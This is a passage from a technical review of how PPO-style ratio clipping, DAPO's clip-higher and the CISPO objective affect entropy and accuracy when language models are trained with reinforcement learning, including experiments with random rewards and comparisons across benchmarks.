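In a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, clipping seems to have kept training stable without being the source of the accuracy gain. This is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping.

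### Small but constant

The bound is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares the sizes of the two sums and ignores their direction. Under random rewards, *N* is as often positive as negative, so it mostly cancels across many answers. The real clip removes rewards above the upper limit and leaves penalties, so its effect can keep the same direction from one answer to the next.

In a simple model, each answer pushes some quantity up or down by 1 at random, and the clip adds a constant push of 1/17. After *n* answers, the random pushes typically add up to about √*n* in either direction, while the constant pushes add up to *n*/17. The two are equal at 289 answers. After 10,000 answers, the random part is about 100 and the constant part about 588.

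The clip's real share could be far smaller than 1/17, which is an upper limit. But even a constant push of 1/1,000 would match the noise after a million answers, or about 490 batches of 128 prompts with 16 answers each.

The figure of 17 also describes the value of the objective, while training follows its gradient. For a token at a ratio of 1.25, *C* counts only the 0.05 above the clipping limit, but the clip removes the token's entire gradient, which has a weight of 1.25. But the clip stops only about one token in a thousand, so the gradient it removes is probably a small share of the total, even though rare tokens have larger gradients than common ones. The bound's main weakness is therefore that it does not measure direction.

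Clipping turned a rise in entropy into a steady fall in these runs, so clipping a tiny share of tokens can have a consistent effect. Chen and colleagues also estimated whether random updates without clipping should raise or lower the entropy of the model's answers to 500 training questions. They estimated a rise for 358 of the questions, so clipping lowered entropy despite a tendency for it to rise.

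Clipping's effect on accuracy is less consistent than its effect on entropy. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME papers, entropy fell with the clip on, but accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement. Without the clip, entropy rose, and accuracy improved in some runs and fell in others. Concentrating probability on the model's most probable answers helps only if those answers tend to be right, which is less likely on hard problems. Clipping can therefore raise accuracy on some problems and lower it on others.

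### Gains while the clip never acted

A training program can have clipping switched on without it ever changing an update. This happened when Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers have released copies from many stages of its training, on arithmetic word problems generated from templates. Each group of answers got a single update, so the current and old policies were identical when the program computed the ratios, and every ratio was 1.

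In their first controlled study, which had 55 runs, no token's ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in any of the 27,500 updates, so the clipping bias was zero throughout. The table shows the runs with random rewards, five for each combination of starting copy and group size. Mid-training is a later stage that uses a smaller, curated set of texts.

| Starting copy | Four answers per group: runs gaining over 10 points | Mean change (points) | Eight answers per group: runs gaining over 10 points | Mean change (points) |
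|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 1 of 5 | +7.5 | 0 of 5 | +0.8 |
| Early mid-training | 2 of 5 | +8.9 | 0 of 5 | −4.0 |
| End of mid-training | 2 of 5 | +13.8 | 0 of 5 | −6.1 |

One run rose from 16.0% to 85.5%, so a model can evidently make a large gain from random rewards even when clipping doesn't contribute. The difference between group sizes is less certain, because an earlier and much larger set of exploratory runs showed almost none between groups of four and eight answers.

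Another possible source of drift in these runs was a small term the program added, which lowered the probability of every sampled token, whatever its reward. The term's effect would roughly cancel out if the model sampled from its full distribution, but here the model sampled only from the most probable tokens, which together held 95% of the probability.

In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues removed this term, the clip and the ratio itself. They stored a fixed set of answers with coin-toss rewards, then trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on it, one from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training. When the earlier checkpoint wrote the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the later checkpoint wrote them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%.

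Mao and colleagues repeated the ordinary procedure 32 times from the end of mid-training, with four answers per group. Accuracy started at about 20.5% and ended at 14.0% on average. Three runs gained more than ten points, while 15 finished at 5% or below. Across 12 copies of the model from mid-training, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. In this setting, random rewards mainly produce large changes in both directions, so reporting only the best run would be misleading.

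The scoring method also affects the results. Some copies answered the question and then invented another one, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the invented question. The copy from the end of pre-training scored 2.5% by the main method but 41.5% when the scorer stopped at the start of the new question. By this second method, that copy's accuracy fell during training, while the mid-training copy's still rose from 14.5% to about 39% on average, so the mid-training copy's gain is not just a result of the scoring problem.

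### Other explanations for the gains

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on the model's strength. If most answers are already correct, random rewards have fewer wrong answers to reinforce by mistake. They measure the damage as the total advantage that correct answers would get under true rewards minus what they get under random ones. For *n* correct answers in a group of *G*, without dividing by the standard deviation, the average damage is

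$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the formula gives 3 when 12 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it also gives 3 when four are correct, so the damage falls as models get stronger only among those that are right more than half the time. This damage equals the entire advantage that correct answers would get from true rewards, so random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The calculation can help explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

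Stronger models still gained more from random rewards in several cases. On the AIME training problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B made steady early gains, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not. On easier problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than the 7B version. However, answer quality can't explain every difference between models. In the experiment with stored answers, both copies of OLMo-2 learned from the same answers with the same rewards, so the difference between them must come from the models themselves. Only one of six planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it showed that the later copy changed more, not that it improved more.

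Another possibility is that the Qwen models had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On fresh arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Mao and colleagues saw gains on newly generated problems, which memorised test answers can hardly explain, although OLMo-2's mid-training data did include similar problems. These gains were seldom stable, so they are compatible with the arithmetic result.

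Mao and colleagues propose that random updates sometimes bring out skills the model already has but seldom uses. They tested this by replacing each training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, scores rose or fell by more than ten points in 16 of 32 runs, and the best run reached 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run changed by that much. Task wording seems to determine which skills the updates affect, although the two conditions also used different random strings. The average score with the instruction was 17.5%, slightly below the starting score, so this result too is stronger evidence that random updates change the model than that they teach it anything.

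The clip is not necessary for gains under random rewards. According to Mao and colleagues, even the appendix of *Spurious Rewards* reports occasional strong runs without clipping. The clip may still have made gains larger or more frequent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the original setup. Comparing the studies can't settle this because they used different prompts. Another group, which found no consistent benefit, also used shorter answers, a smaller learning rate and different training problems. A direct test would start from identical copies of the Qwen model, train them identically except for the clip, and measure accuracy and the share of code-style answers over many sets of random rewards.

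## Raising the upper limit: DAPO's clip-higher

If the upper clip lowers entropy, an obvious remedy is to raise the limit. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO and saw entropy fall quickly, until some groups contained nearly identical answers. In *DAPO*, they raised the upper width ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower width ε_low at 0.2.

Yu and colleagues base their argument on the asymmetry described earlier. An upper ratio limit of 1.2 stops a token with probability 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, but never stops a token at 0.9. Clip-higher raises the rare token's limit to 0.0128 and changes nothing for the token at 0.9. They also found that tokens stopped by the upper clip had a mean probability below 0.2.

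Clip-higher raises the limit for a rare token with probability 0.01 by only 0.0008. For a token with probability 0.5, the limit rises fifty times as much, from 0.60 to 0.64. Clip-higher helps rare tokens mainly because they reach the limit more often than common tokens do.

Yu and colleagues did not raise ε_low because they expected a wider lower limit to push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero and shrink the range of answers. One batch could not do this, since raising ε_low from 0.2 to 0.28 would let a token with probability 0.01 fall to 0.0072 instead of 0.008. After ten batches at the limit, though, its probability would be 0.0004 instead of 0.0011.

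### The gain in DAPO's own tests

Entropy stayed higher with clip-higher, and the model's answers were more varied. In the full DAPO run, entropy rose slowly. Yu and colleagues found this slow rise helpful for performance, but they associate very high entropy with gibberish and repetition.

The DAPO ablation adds one change at a time and measures mean accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with 32 answers per problem. Each row of the table also includes the changes from the rows above it.

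| Training recipe | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41 |
| + average over all tokens in the group | 42 |
| + replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-higher adds two of the twenty points when the changes are made in this order. Its effect also overlaps with that of the last change, because more varied answers leave fewer groups that are all right or all wrong. Removing clip-higher from the finished recipe might therefore lower the score by more than two points, or by less.

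A two-point difference is also close to what chance could produce. With 30 problems and 32 answers each, sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of up to 2.2 points, though less if the problems vary in difficulty. Training runs also differ from one another, and that variation can't be estimated from the table's single figure per recipe. The evidence that clip-higher raised entropy in this setup is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised accuracy. The setup also made 16 updates per batch, which gave clipping many chances to take effect.

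### How small limits compound

Raising the upper width by 0.08 can matter more over many batches, because each batch starts from the probability the previous batch left. Suppose a token reaches the upper limit in one batch and the lower limit in another. It ends at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its original probability if both widths are 0.2, and at 1.28 × 0.8 = 1.024 under clip-higher. An upper width of 0.25 would return it to its original probability, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

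After 50 such pairs, a token that started with a probability of 0.01 would be at 0.0013 under the old limits and 0.033 under the new ones. If it reached the upper limit in every batch instead, it would pass 0.50 after 22 batches under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

Real updates don't follow this pattern. The clip doesn't move tokens to either limit, and most stay well inside the range. Those that reach a limit often overshoot it. Rises and falls also don't have to alternate, and a token that improves answers should rise more often than it falls. The probabilities at a position sum to 1, so they can't all grow by 2.4%.

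The model also has to sample a token before the clip can affect it. If 16 answers all reach the same position, a token with probability 0.01 has about a 15% chance of appearing there in at least one of them. When it doesn't appear, updates from other tokens still change its probability, and the clip doesn't directly limit that change.

The logit change needed to reach each limit is a more realistic guide. For a token with probability 0.01, clip-higher increases the change needed to reach the upper limit from 0.18 to 0.25, so the lower limit, at 0.23, is now closer. With these clip widths, the lower limit is closer at every starting probability. If noise moves logits up and down equally, the clip should then stop more decreases than increases in the probabilities of rare tokens, which would tend to raise entropy.

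### Changing one limit at a time

We can check the pairing calculation against training runs. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the mathematics problems released with DAPO. They tried a higher upper limit, a looser lower limit, a tighter lower limit and no clip at all. The accuracy columns show averages over five mathematics benchmarks with 64 answers per question, and the last column is the product of the two limits.

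| Setting | Final entropy | Mean accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Product of limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both widths 0.2, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 0.96 |
| Upper width 0.28 (clip-higher) | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 1.024 |
| Lower width 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 | 0.864 |
| Lower width 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 | 1.056 |
| No clip | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 | – |
| Both widths 0.2, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | – |

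Each change to a limit moved entropy in the direction that Park and colleagues' formula suggests. Clip-higher ended with about 30 times the entropy of the standard setting, and with much more than the run without a clip. The second difference also fits the formula, because the lower limit supports entropy and removing the clip removes that limit.

The product of the limits, however, does not predict the size of the effect well. The run with the tighter lower limit had the largest product but ended with less than a tenth of clip-higher's entropy, probably because the lower clip affects only tokens that the model sampled in failed answers. When training raises the probability of a rewarded token, it lowers the probability of every other token at that position, sampled or not, and a tighter lower limit does not prevent this. Jin and colleagues identify tokens with positive advantages as the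 main cause of entropy collapse. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they excluded tokens with negative advantages from training, and at 0.88 when they excluded tokens with positive advantages.

The effect on entropy also depends on which positive-advantage tokens lose their update. When Jin and colleagues dropped the updates of a small random selection of these tokens, entropy ended at 0.058, about three times the standard value. Such a selection consists mostly of likely tokens, since they make up most of the text. The upper clip also drops positive-advantage updates, but it selects unlikely tokens and lowers entropy.

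Clip-higher increased entropy and raised coverage by 2.5 points, but mean accuracy fell by one point. Park and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their runs without the upper clip, where only coverage clearly improved. The fall in accuracy comes from AMC 2023, a benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy dropped from 75.4% to 67.6%. On the other four benchmarks, average accuracy rose by 0.7 points. The gain on AIME 2024 was 1.9 points, almost exactly what Yu and colleagues found with a larger model.

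Outside mathematics, clip-higher did worse. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model solved 3.6% before training, 12.4% after standard GRPO and 5.9% with clip-higher. Average coverage on programming and instruction-following fell from 52.5% to 49.3%. The training data contained only mathematics, so these scores measure how well the improvement carried over to other tasks. Jin and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across training runs for any of these settings.

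The last row of the table may be the least favorable to clip-higher. With one update per batch, the clip never acts, and that run matched or slightly beat clip-higher on both mathematics measures. Much of the loss of variety that clip-higher prevented came from reusing the batch. Reuse also amplifies the effect of the limits. With more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under the standard limits and rose faster under clip-higher.

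### Adapting the limit to measured entropy

A fixed upper limit of 1.28 does not steer entropy toward a target, so entropy can keep drifting. Jin and colleagues proposed controlling it by lowering the weight on positive-advantage tokens whenever entropy fell below 0.2 and raising the weight otherwise. Entropy ended at 0.19, and the model reached a mean accuracy of 45.7% and coverage of 73.2% on the mathematics benchmarks.

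Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted the upper limit itself. Their method, ADAPO, keeps ε_low at 0.2 and starts ε_high at 0.28. After each batch it compares entropy with the value measured in the first one:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{high}} \leftarrow \begin{cases}\min(1.05\,\varepsilon_{\text{high}},\ 0.32) & \text{if entropy is below its initial value}\\ \max(0.95\,\varepsilon_{\text{high}},\ 0.2) & \text{if entropy is above it}\end{cases}$$

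From its starting value, ε_high can reach 0.32 in three batches or return to 0.2 in seven.

The experiments used Qwen3 models on AIME problems and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks completed by operating simulated apps. The version of DAPO tested differs from LOOP, a close relative of GRPO, only in its upper limit, so comparing the two isolates the effect of clip-higher. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy over training, and LOOP behaved much the same. DAPO kept considerably more, but in some runs, including those with the 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, its entropy rose uncontrollably. ADAPO held entropy steady and scored higher than DAPO.

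The same experiments suggest that clip-higher helps a model learn a second task, a benefit that accuracy on a single task would not show. Petrenko and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on AIME problems and then on AppWorld, or in the reverse order. On average over three seeds, models first trained with GRPO learned poorly in the second stage, while those first trained with DAPO could still explore. However, the best AppWorld score came from a model trained with one update per batch and no clipping, which completed 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones.

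Rounding can cancel the effect of clip-higher. Many training systems round log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, before computing the ratio. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding makes the computed ratio too high on average. They also found that it caused more tokens to reach the upper limit and fewer to reach the lower one, the opposite of what clip-higher is meant to do. With the eight-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, DAPO's entropy collapsed at first, but it rose rapidly once they stopped the rounding and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format.

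The proven bias is probably too small to explain this reversal alone. Near a probability of 0.01, bfloat16 stores log-probabilities in steps of about 0.03. If the two rounding errors are independent, they can shift a ratio by about 3% in either direction but raise its average by less than 0.01%. Since both fixes were applied together, the more precise training format may have caused much of the reversal. Either way, a run labelled "clip-higher" can gain or lose entropy depending on software details that papers often leave out.

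### Promoting unlikely tokens

Higher entropy doesn't show that the model has started choosing tokens it once gave low probability, which was the original purpose of clip-higher. Meng, Huang and colleagues looked for such choices directly in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). They took answers written by a trained model and compared its next-token probabilities at each position with those of the base model, which had not yet undergone reinforcement learning.

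In Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, the difference from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of positions. At the positions that had changed most, Meng and colleagues checked the trained model's top choices against the base model's probabilities. About 5% of those choices had a base probability below 0.01, which amounts to fewer than 1% of all positions. More than 80% of the choices were already among the base model's top three.

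For SimpleRL, a GRPO-trained version of the same model, the share below 0.01 was nearly zero. That comparison can't isolate the effect of clip-higher, because the two models differ in their training data and only SimpleRL's training penalised drift from a reference model. So Meng and colleagues also compared two DAPO runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data, with upper widths of 0.28 and 0.2. Clip-higher substantially raised the share of top choices to which the base model had assigned very low probability.

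With clip-higher, the trained model also differed noticeably from the base model at more positions, including some where the base model had been confident, but the largest differences were smaller than with a width of 0.2. It reordered its top few candidates more often than the 0.2 run did. Further down the ranking, the 0.2 run changed the order more, sometimes placing a token third that the base model had ranked very low. Meng and colleagues point out that such a token may have almost no probability, since the 0.2 run puts nearly all of it on the top one or two tokens.

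This is good evidence that clip-higher does what Yu and colleagues intended, at least in one seven-billion-parameter model. It is less clear whether the promoted tokens improve reasoning. Meng and colleagues showed that replacing about 8% of the tokens in the 32-billion-parameter base model's answers with the DAPO-trained model's choices raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 8% to over 44%. But they chose positions by how much the two models differed, so the replacements were mostly tokens that were already plausible under the base model. They suggest that the rare promotions may matter too, but did not test them separately.

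### Where the clip still acts

Clip-higher raises the cut-off but doesn't change what happens beyond it. In the earlier example of the shared correct opening, the standard clip turned a total push of +2.17 into −2.17 at a ratio of 1.25. Under clip-higher, 1.25 is below the new limit, so the total stays at +2.17. At a ratio of 1.30, however, clip-higher also reverses the total, from +2.25 to −2.25. Qi and colleagues still found words such as "Wait" and "Since" among the tokens clipped at the 1.28 limit.

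Clip-higher doesn't change the rule for failed answers, including the penalties that grow with the ratio, so it doesn't directly protect a sound step that appears only in failed answers.

Indirect effects could help or hurt the step. If the model's answers are more varied, the same step may appear in a correct answer and receive some credit there. But clip-higher also lets the probabilities of rewarded tokens rise further within a batch. If a later failed answer contains the same token in the same context, the token's ratio is then higher and the update pushes it down harder. For example, an advantage of −0.58 produces a push of −0.78 at a ratio of 1.35, compared with −0.73 at 1.25.

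## Keeping the clipped tokens: CISPO and related objectives

CISPO lets every token keep its gradient, whereas clip-higher only changes the ratio at which a token loses it. MiniMax developed CISPO for the 456-billion-parameter reasoning model described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). In MiniMax's first experiments, training with GRPO failed to produce long chains of reasoning, and after a series of ablations MiniMax concluded that clipping was the cause. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often change the direction of an answer, had low probabilities in the base model. Their ratios tended to be high after the first update on a batch, so clipping removed them from the later updates.

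MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, so a token clipped early could miss many of them. Suppose each update uses a different sixteenth of the answers, and the first raises the logit of "Wait" by 0.2 wherever the word had a probability of about 0.01. Its ratio is then 1.22. With an upper limit of 1.2, correct answers in the remaining 15 updates can no longer reinforce the word. A limit of 1.28 would allow one more update to reinforce it, but a second rise of the same size would take the ratio to 1.48. This fits MiniMax's report that clip-higher helped less in its setup.

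MiniMax describes only the upper clip's effect. Qi and colleagues later found "Wait" among the tokens most often clipped at both limits, so the lower clip also blocks some of the penalties the word would receive in failed answers. Numerical noise may also have pushed some rare tokens past a limit, because MiniMax's training and generation software assigned noticeably different probabilities to the same tokens until the company raised the precision of the output layer.

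### The CISPO loss

PPO's gradient comes from the ratio, so no gradient is left once the clip replaces the ratio with a constant. CISPO takes its gradient from the log-probability and uses the ratio only as a weight:

$$J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\operatorname{sg}(\hat r_{i,t})\,A_i\,\log p_{\text{now}}(i,t)\right]$$

$$\hat r_{i,t}=\operatorname{clip}\big(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon^{\text{IS}}_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon^{\text{IS}}_{\text{high}}\big)$$

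The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds the weight constant during differentiation. Each token's gradient is therefore $\hat r A\,\nabla\log p_{\text{now}}$, which is not zero at either limit.

Without the stop-gradient, the loss could move a token's probability in the wrong direction. The derivative of *r* log *p* is *r*(1 + log *p*)∇log *p*, because the ratio also depends on the current probability. For a token with probability 0.01, 1 + log *p* is about −3.6, so a reward would make the token less likely.

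MiniMax set the lower width so large that it had no effect, and tuned only the upper one. Below the cap, CISPO then has exactly the gradient of the token-level objective without clipping. Its bias, measured as before, comes only from tokens above the cap *c*:

$$b_{\text{CISPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t:\,r_t>c}(r_t-c)\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_{\text{now}}(t)\Big]$$

A ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the old probability, so a cap of 5 cannot affect any token that started above 0.2.

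The next table gives the multiplier on *A* ∇log *p* for one token. The cap of 5 is the one used in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which trains language models to bargain. The last column uses limits of 0.8 and 1.2, as in the CISPO baseline of *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026).

| Advantage | Ratio | PPO, both widths 0.2 | CISPO, cap 5, no floor | CISPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
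| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Positive | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Negative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Negative | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 |

Both versions of CISPO treat positive and negative advantages alike, so a step gets the same weight whether it appears in a correct or a failed answer. With random rewards and one update per answer in each batch, the average gradient is therefore zero again, which removes the consistent drift that clipping can cause.

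The drawback is that CISPO keeps raising a token's probability even after it has risen a lot. With a high cap, if a token in a correct answer has a ratio of 4, CISPO still pushes it up with a weight of 4, whereas PPO would have stopped at a ratio of 1.2. CISPO is then close to GRPO with the ratio weights kept and the clip removed, which was unstable in Zhang and colleagues' Countdown runs with only two updates per batch.

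### Penalties below 0.8

Without a floor, penalties in failed answers continue after PPO would have stopped them, but they weaken as the token's probability falls. A rough calculation of this effect starts with a token at probability 0.01 that is penalized at each of 16 updates, with a deliberately large step that lowers its logit by 0.2 times the weight.

| Rule | Ratio after 16 updates | Probability |
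|---|---|---|
| PPO, lower limit 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.0070 |
| CISPO, no floor | 0.23 | 0.0023 |
| CISPO, floor at 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |

PPO stops lowering the probability after two updates. Under CISPO without a floor, each penalty is smaller than the last, and the probability eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of updates. A floor makes these penalties harsher because it keeps the weight at 0.8, so the probability shrinks by a constant factor with each update. A result for "CISPO" may therefore depend on whether the run used a floor.

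In Qi and colleagues' experiment with rare tokens, entropy collapsed only when they removed the lower limit and kept the upper one. CISPO restores the updates that either limit would block.

MiniMax includes an optional mask that restores PPO's clipping. The mask multiplies a token's term by 0 where PPO's clip would remove the token's gradient, and by 1 elsewhere. With this mask and no limits on the weight, the gradient is exactly PPO's. Adding a cap on the weight limits PPO's enlarged penalties but keeps them, whereas dual clip drops them. DPPO also uses a mask of this kind.

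### MiniMax's test and the ScaleRL comparison

MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training Qwen2.5-32B on the DAPO mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, CISPO scored higher than both after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's score in half the steps. The comparison with DAPO comes closer to isolating the effect of the clip, because MiniMax combined CISPO with two DAPO features that GRPO lacks, a length penalty and the replacement of groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Replacing those groups had added eight points in DAPO's own ablation. The evidence is one company's test of its own method on 30 problems, and MiniMax doesn't report how much repeated runs varied.

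Khatri and colleagues, who did not develop CISPO, ran a much larger study for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They fitted each training curve with

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max}-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where *C* is the compute spent, *R*₀ the starting reward, *R*_max the ceiling, *C*_mid the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and *B* the steepness of the rise.

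The curve distinguishes how fast a method improves from how high its score eventually gets. Suppose two methods start at zero with *B* = 1, and one has a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, the other a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 2,000. After 1,000 hours the first leads by 0.25 to 0.20, but after 10,000 hours the second leads by 0.50 to 0.45. MiniMax's finding that CISPO needs half the steps is about speed, so it doesn't by itself show that CISPO reaches a higher final score. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which uses CISPO, cites Khatri and colleagues for the claim that CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms.

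Khatri and colleagues recommend CISPO as the default because it needs less tuning. With the lower limit at 0, they varied CISPO's cap over a wide range and saw little difference in performance, while DAPO- and GRPO-style objectives were highly sensitive to the clipping threshold. With careful tuning, CISPO, GSPO and the DAPO-style objective could all be competitive.

This difference in sensitivity makes sense because moving PPO's limit from 1.2 to 1.28 raises some tokens' weights from zero to above 1.2, while moving CISPO's cap only changes how heavily a few extreme tokens count. CISPO's low sensitivity to its cap also suggests that those extreme tokens have little influence in these runs, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and Chen's view that a few very large ratios can collapse entropy.

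*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes MiniMax's continued use of CISPO, now to train a 230-billion-parameter model that works as an agent. The ratio is limited to between 0 and 1 + ε_high, and because ratios are never negative, the lower limit again has no effect. The advantages have changed more than the clipping. MiniMax adds rewards during the task, including penalties for malformed tool calls and for mixing languages, and each step's advantage counts only the rewards still to come, so tokens in the same answer can have different advantages. MiniMax's continued use of CISPO shows that it works in large production runs, but the M2 results can't be credited to the objective because the rewards and advantages changed too.

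### Six tasks on which CISPO did worse than PPO

A more recent comparison was unfavorable to CISPO. In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on six interactive tasks, including online shopping, operating simulated apps and survival games. The model being trained made one update per batch, but the copy that generated the answers received new parameters only after every 64 updates, so the answers usually came from an older version of the model.

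The PPO baseline has two ratios. The first compares the current policy with a separately stored recent copy and is clipped at 0.8 and 1.2. The second corrects for the difference between that copy and the policy that generated the answers. The table gives mean final scores over three training runs. Scores for Crafter and Craftax are on the games' own scales, and the others are percentages.

| Task | Ratio weights, no cap | CISPO, cap 5 | PPO-style clip | Score centering, cap 2 | Score centering and KL penalty, cap 2 |
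|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 40.94 | 0.00 | 74.81 | 52.21 | 74.80 |
| TextWorld Cooking | 21.77 | 19.77 | 99.73 | 92.14 | 99.95 |
| AppWorld | 6.43 | 0.00 | 9.36 | 12.28 | 14.04 |
| BabyAI | 0.13 | 0.00 | 1.83 | 0.30 | 18.06 |
| Crafter | 1.02 | 0.57 | 9.34 | 3.27 | 14.21 |
| Craftax | 0.83 | 0.39 | 4.04 | 3.20 | 4.71 |

CISPO came last on all six tasks. Bai and colleagues were promoting the method in the final column, and CISPO and the PPO-style clip were both baselines, so they had no obvious reason to favour either. Capping the weights did not help on average either, though the uncapped runs varied so much on WebShop (a standard deviation of 36 points) that the gap there is weak evidence.

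One possible cause is a side effect of the cap. Suppose an answer has already gone wrong, so that every possible next token leads to failure and has an advantage of −1. There is nothing to learn at this position, and the average push should be zero. Say the old policy gave two tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the current policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 6 and 0.44. The average push on the first token's logit has one part from each token that the old policy might have sampled:

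| Rule | From the first token | From the second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratio weights | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 |
| CISPO, cap 5 | −0.20 | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| PPO, both widths 0.2 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |

CISPO's cap weakens the penalty on the token that has risen in probability, so the total pushes that token further up. PPO removes the penalty on the token that has fallen, so the total pulls the policy back towards its old probabilities. With an advantage of +1 for both tokens, PPO again gives −0.24, while CISPO gives −0.04. PPO's bias is larger in this example, but it always opposes drift from the old probabilities. CISPO's smaller bias can add to that drift when answers are failing.

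Score centering removes this side effect by subtracting the average weighted push at each position. It scored higher than CISPO on all six tasks in the table, but still trailed the PPO-style clip on five. With an added KL penalty, which keeps the model near the policy that wrote the answers, it matched or beat the clip on all six. The lack of such a constraint therefore seems to have hurt CISPO more than the bias from its cap did. The comparison isn't exact, because the centred runs also used a lower cap of 2.

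The results differed on software engineering tasks. In single runs at the lower of two learning rates, CISPO scored 52.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and the run with uncapped weights scored 57.1%. When Bai and colleagues doubled the learning rate, CISPO scored 51.5% and the uncapped run fell to 0.4%, so the cap prevented a collapse at the higher rate. The experiment did not include a run with PPO-style clipping for comparison.

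MiniMax's results and those of Bai and colleagues can both be correct, because the experiments differed. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch with a 32-billion-parameter model on single-answer mathematics problems. Bai and colleagues used a smaller model, older data and tasks in which an early action changes everything the model sees afterwards. CISPO relies on other factors to keep the policy being trained close to the one that generated the data, and the two could drift further apart in Bai and colleagues' setting.

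### Breakdown late in long answers

Training became unstable when MiniMax extended M1's answers from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens. Late in training at each length, the ends of the answers became garbled. MiniMax traced the problem to failed answers, which grew longer much faster than correct ones and reached the length limit first. Large negative gradients then accumulated in the later parts of the text.

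For example, in the earlier group of eight, the advantages of the two correct and six failed answers sum to zero. But if each correct answer has 10,000 tokens and each failed one has 40,000, the advantages summed over tokens are about +35,000 for the correct answers and −139,000 for the failed ones. Only failed answers continue past token 10,000, so all the updates from tokens beyond that point push their probabilities down.

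MiniMax made three changes:

- It stopped generating an answer once 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.
- It combined averaging within each answer with averaging over tokens, so that long failures counted for less.
- It lowered both the limit on the overall gradient size and CISPO's cap.

Restoring PPO's lower clip might not have prevented the breakdown. A token at probability 0.99 has to fall below 0.79 before that clip takes effect, so both rules would have kept penalising confident, repetitive text until then. Below that point, PPO would stop penalising the token, but CISPO would continue. MiniMax attributes the breakdown to GRPO's advantages and the token averaging, not the missing lower clip, but it made its three changes together and did not separate their effects. Lowering the cap is a partial remedy at best, because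 it affects only tokens whose probability has risen since the model wrote them.

### GPPO and CE-GPPO

Gradient-preserving clipping policy optimisation (GPPO) changes PPO less than CISPO does. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Klear-Reasoner* to train an eight-billion-parameter model. They argue that PPO's upper clip discards exploratory tokens in correct answers, and that its lower clip slows learning from failures because the model has to write a similar bad answer again before training can lower its probability further.

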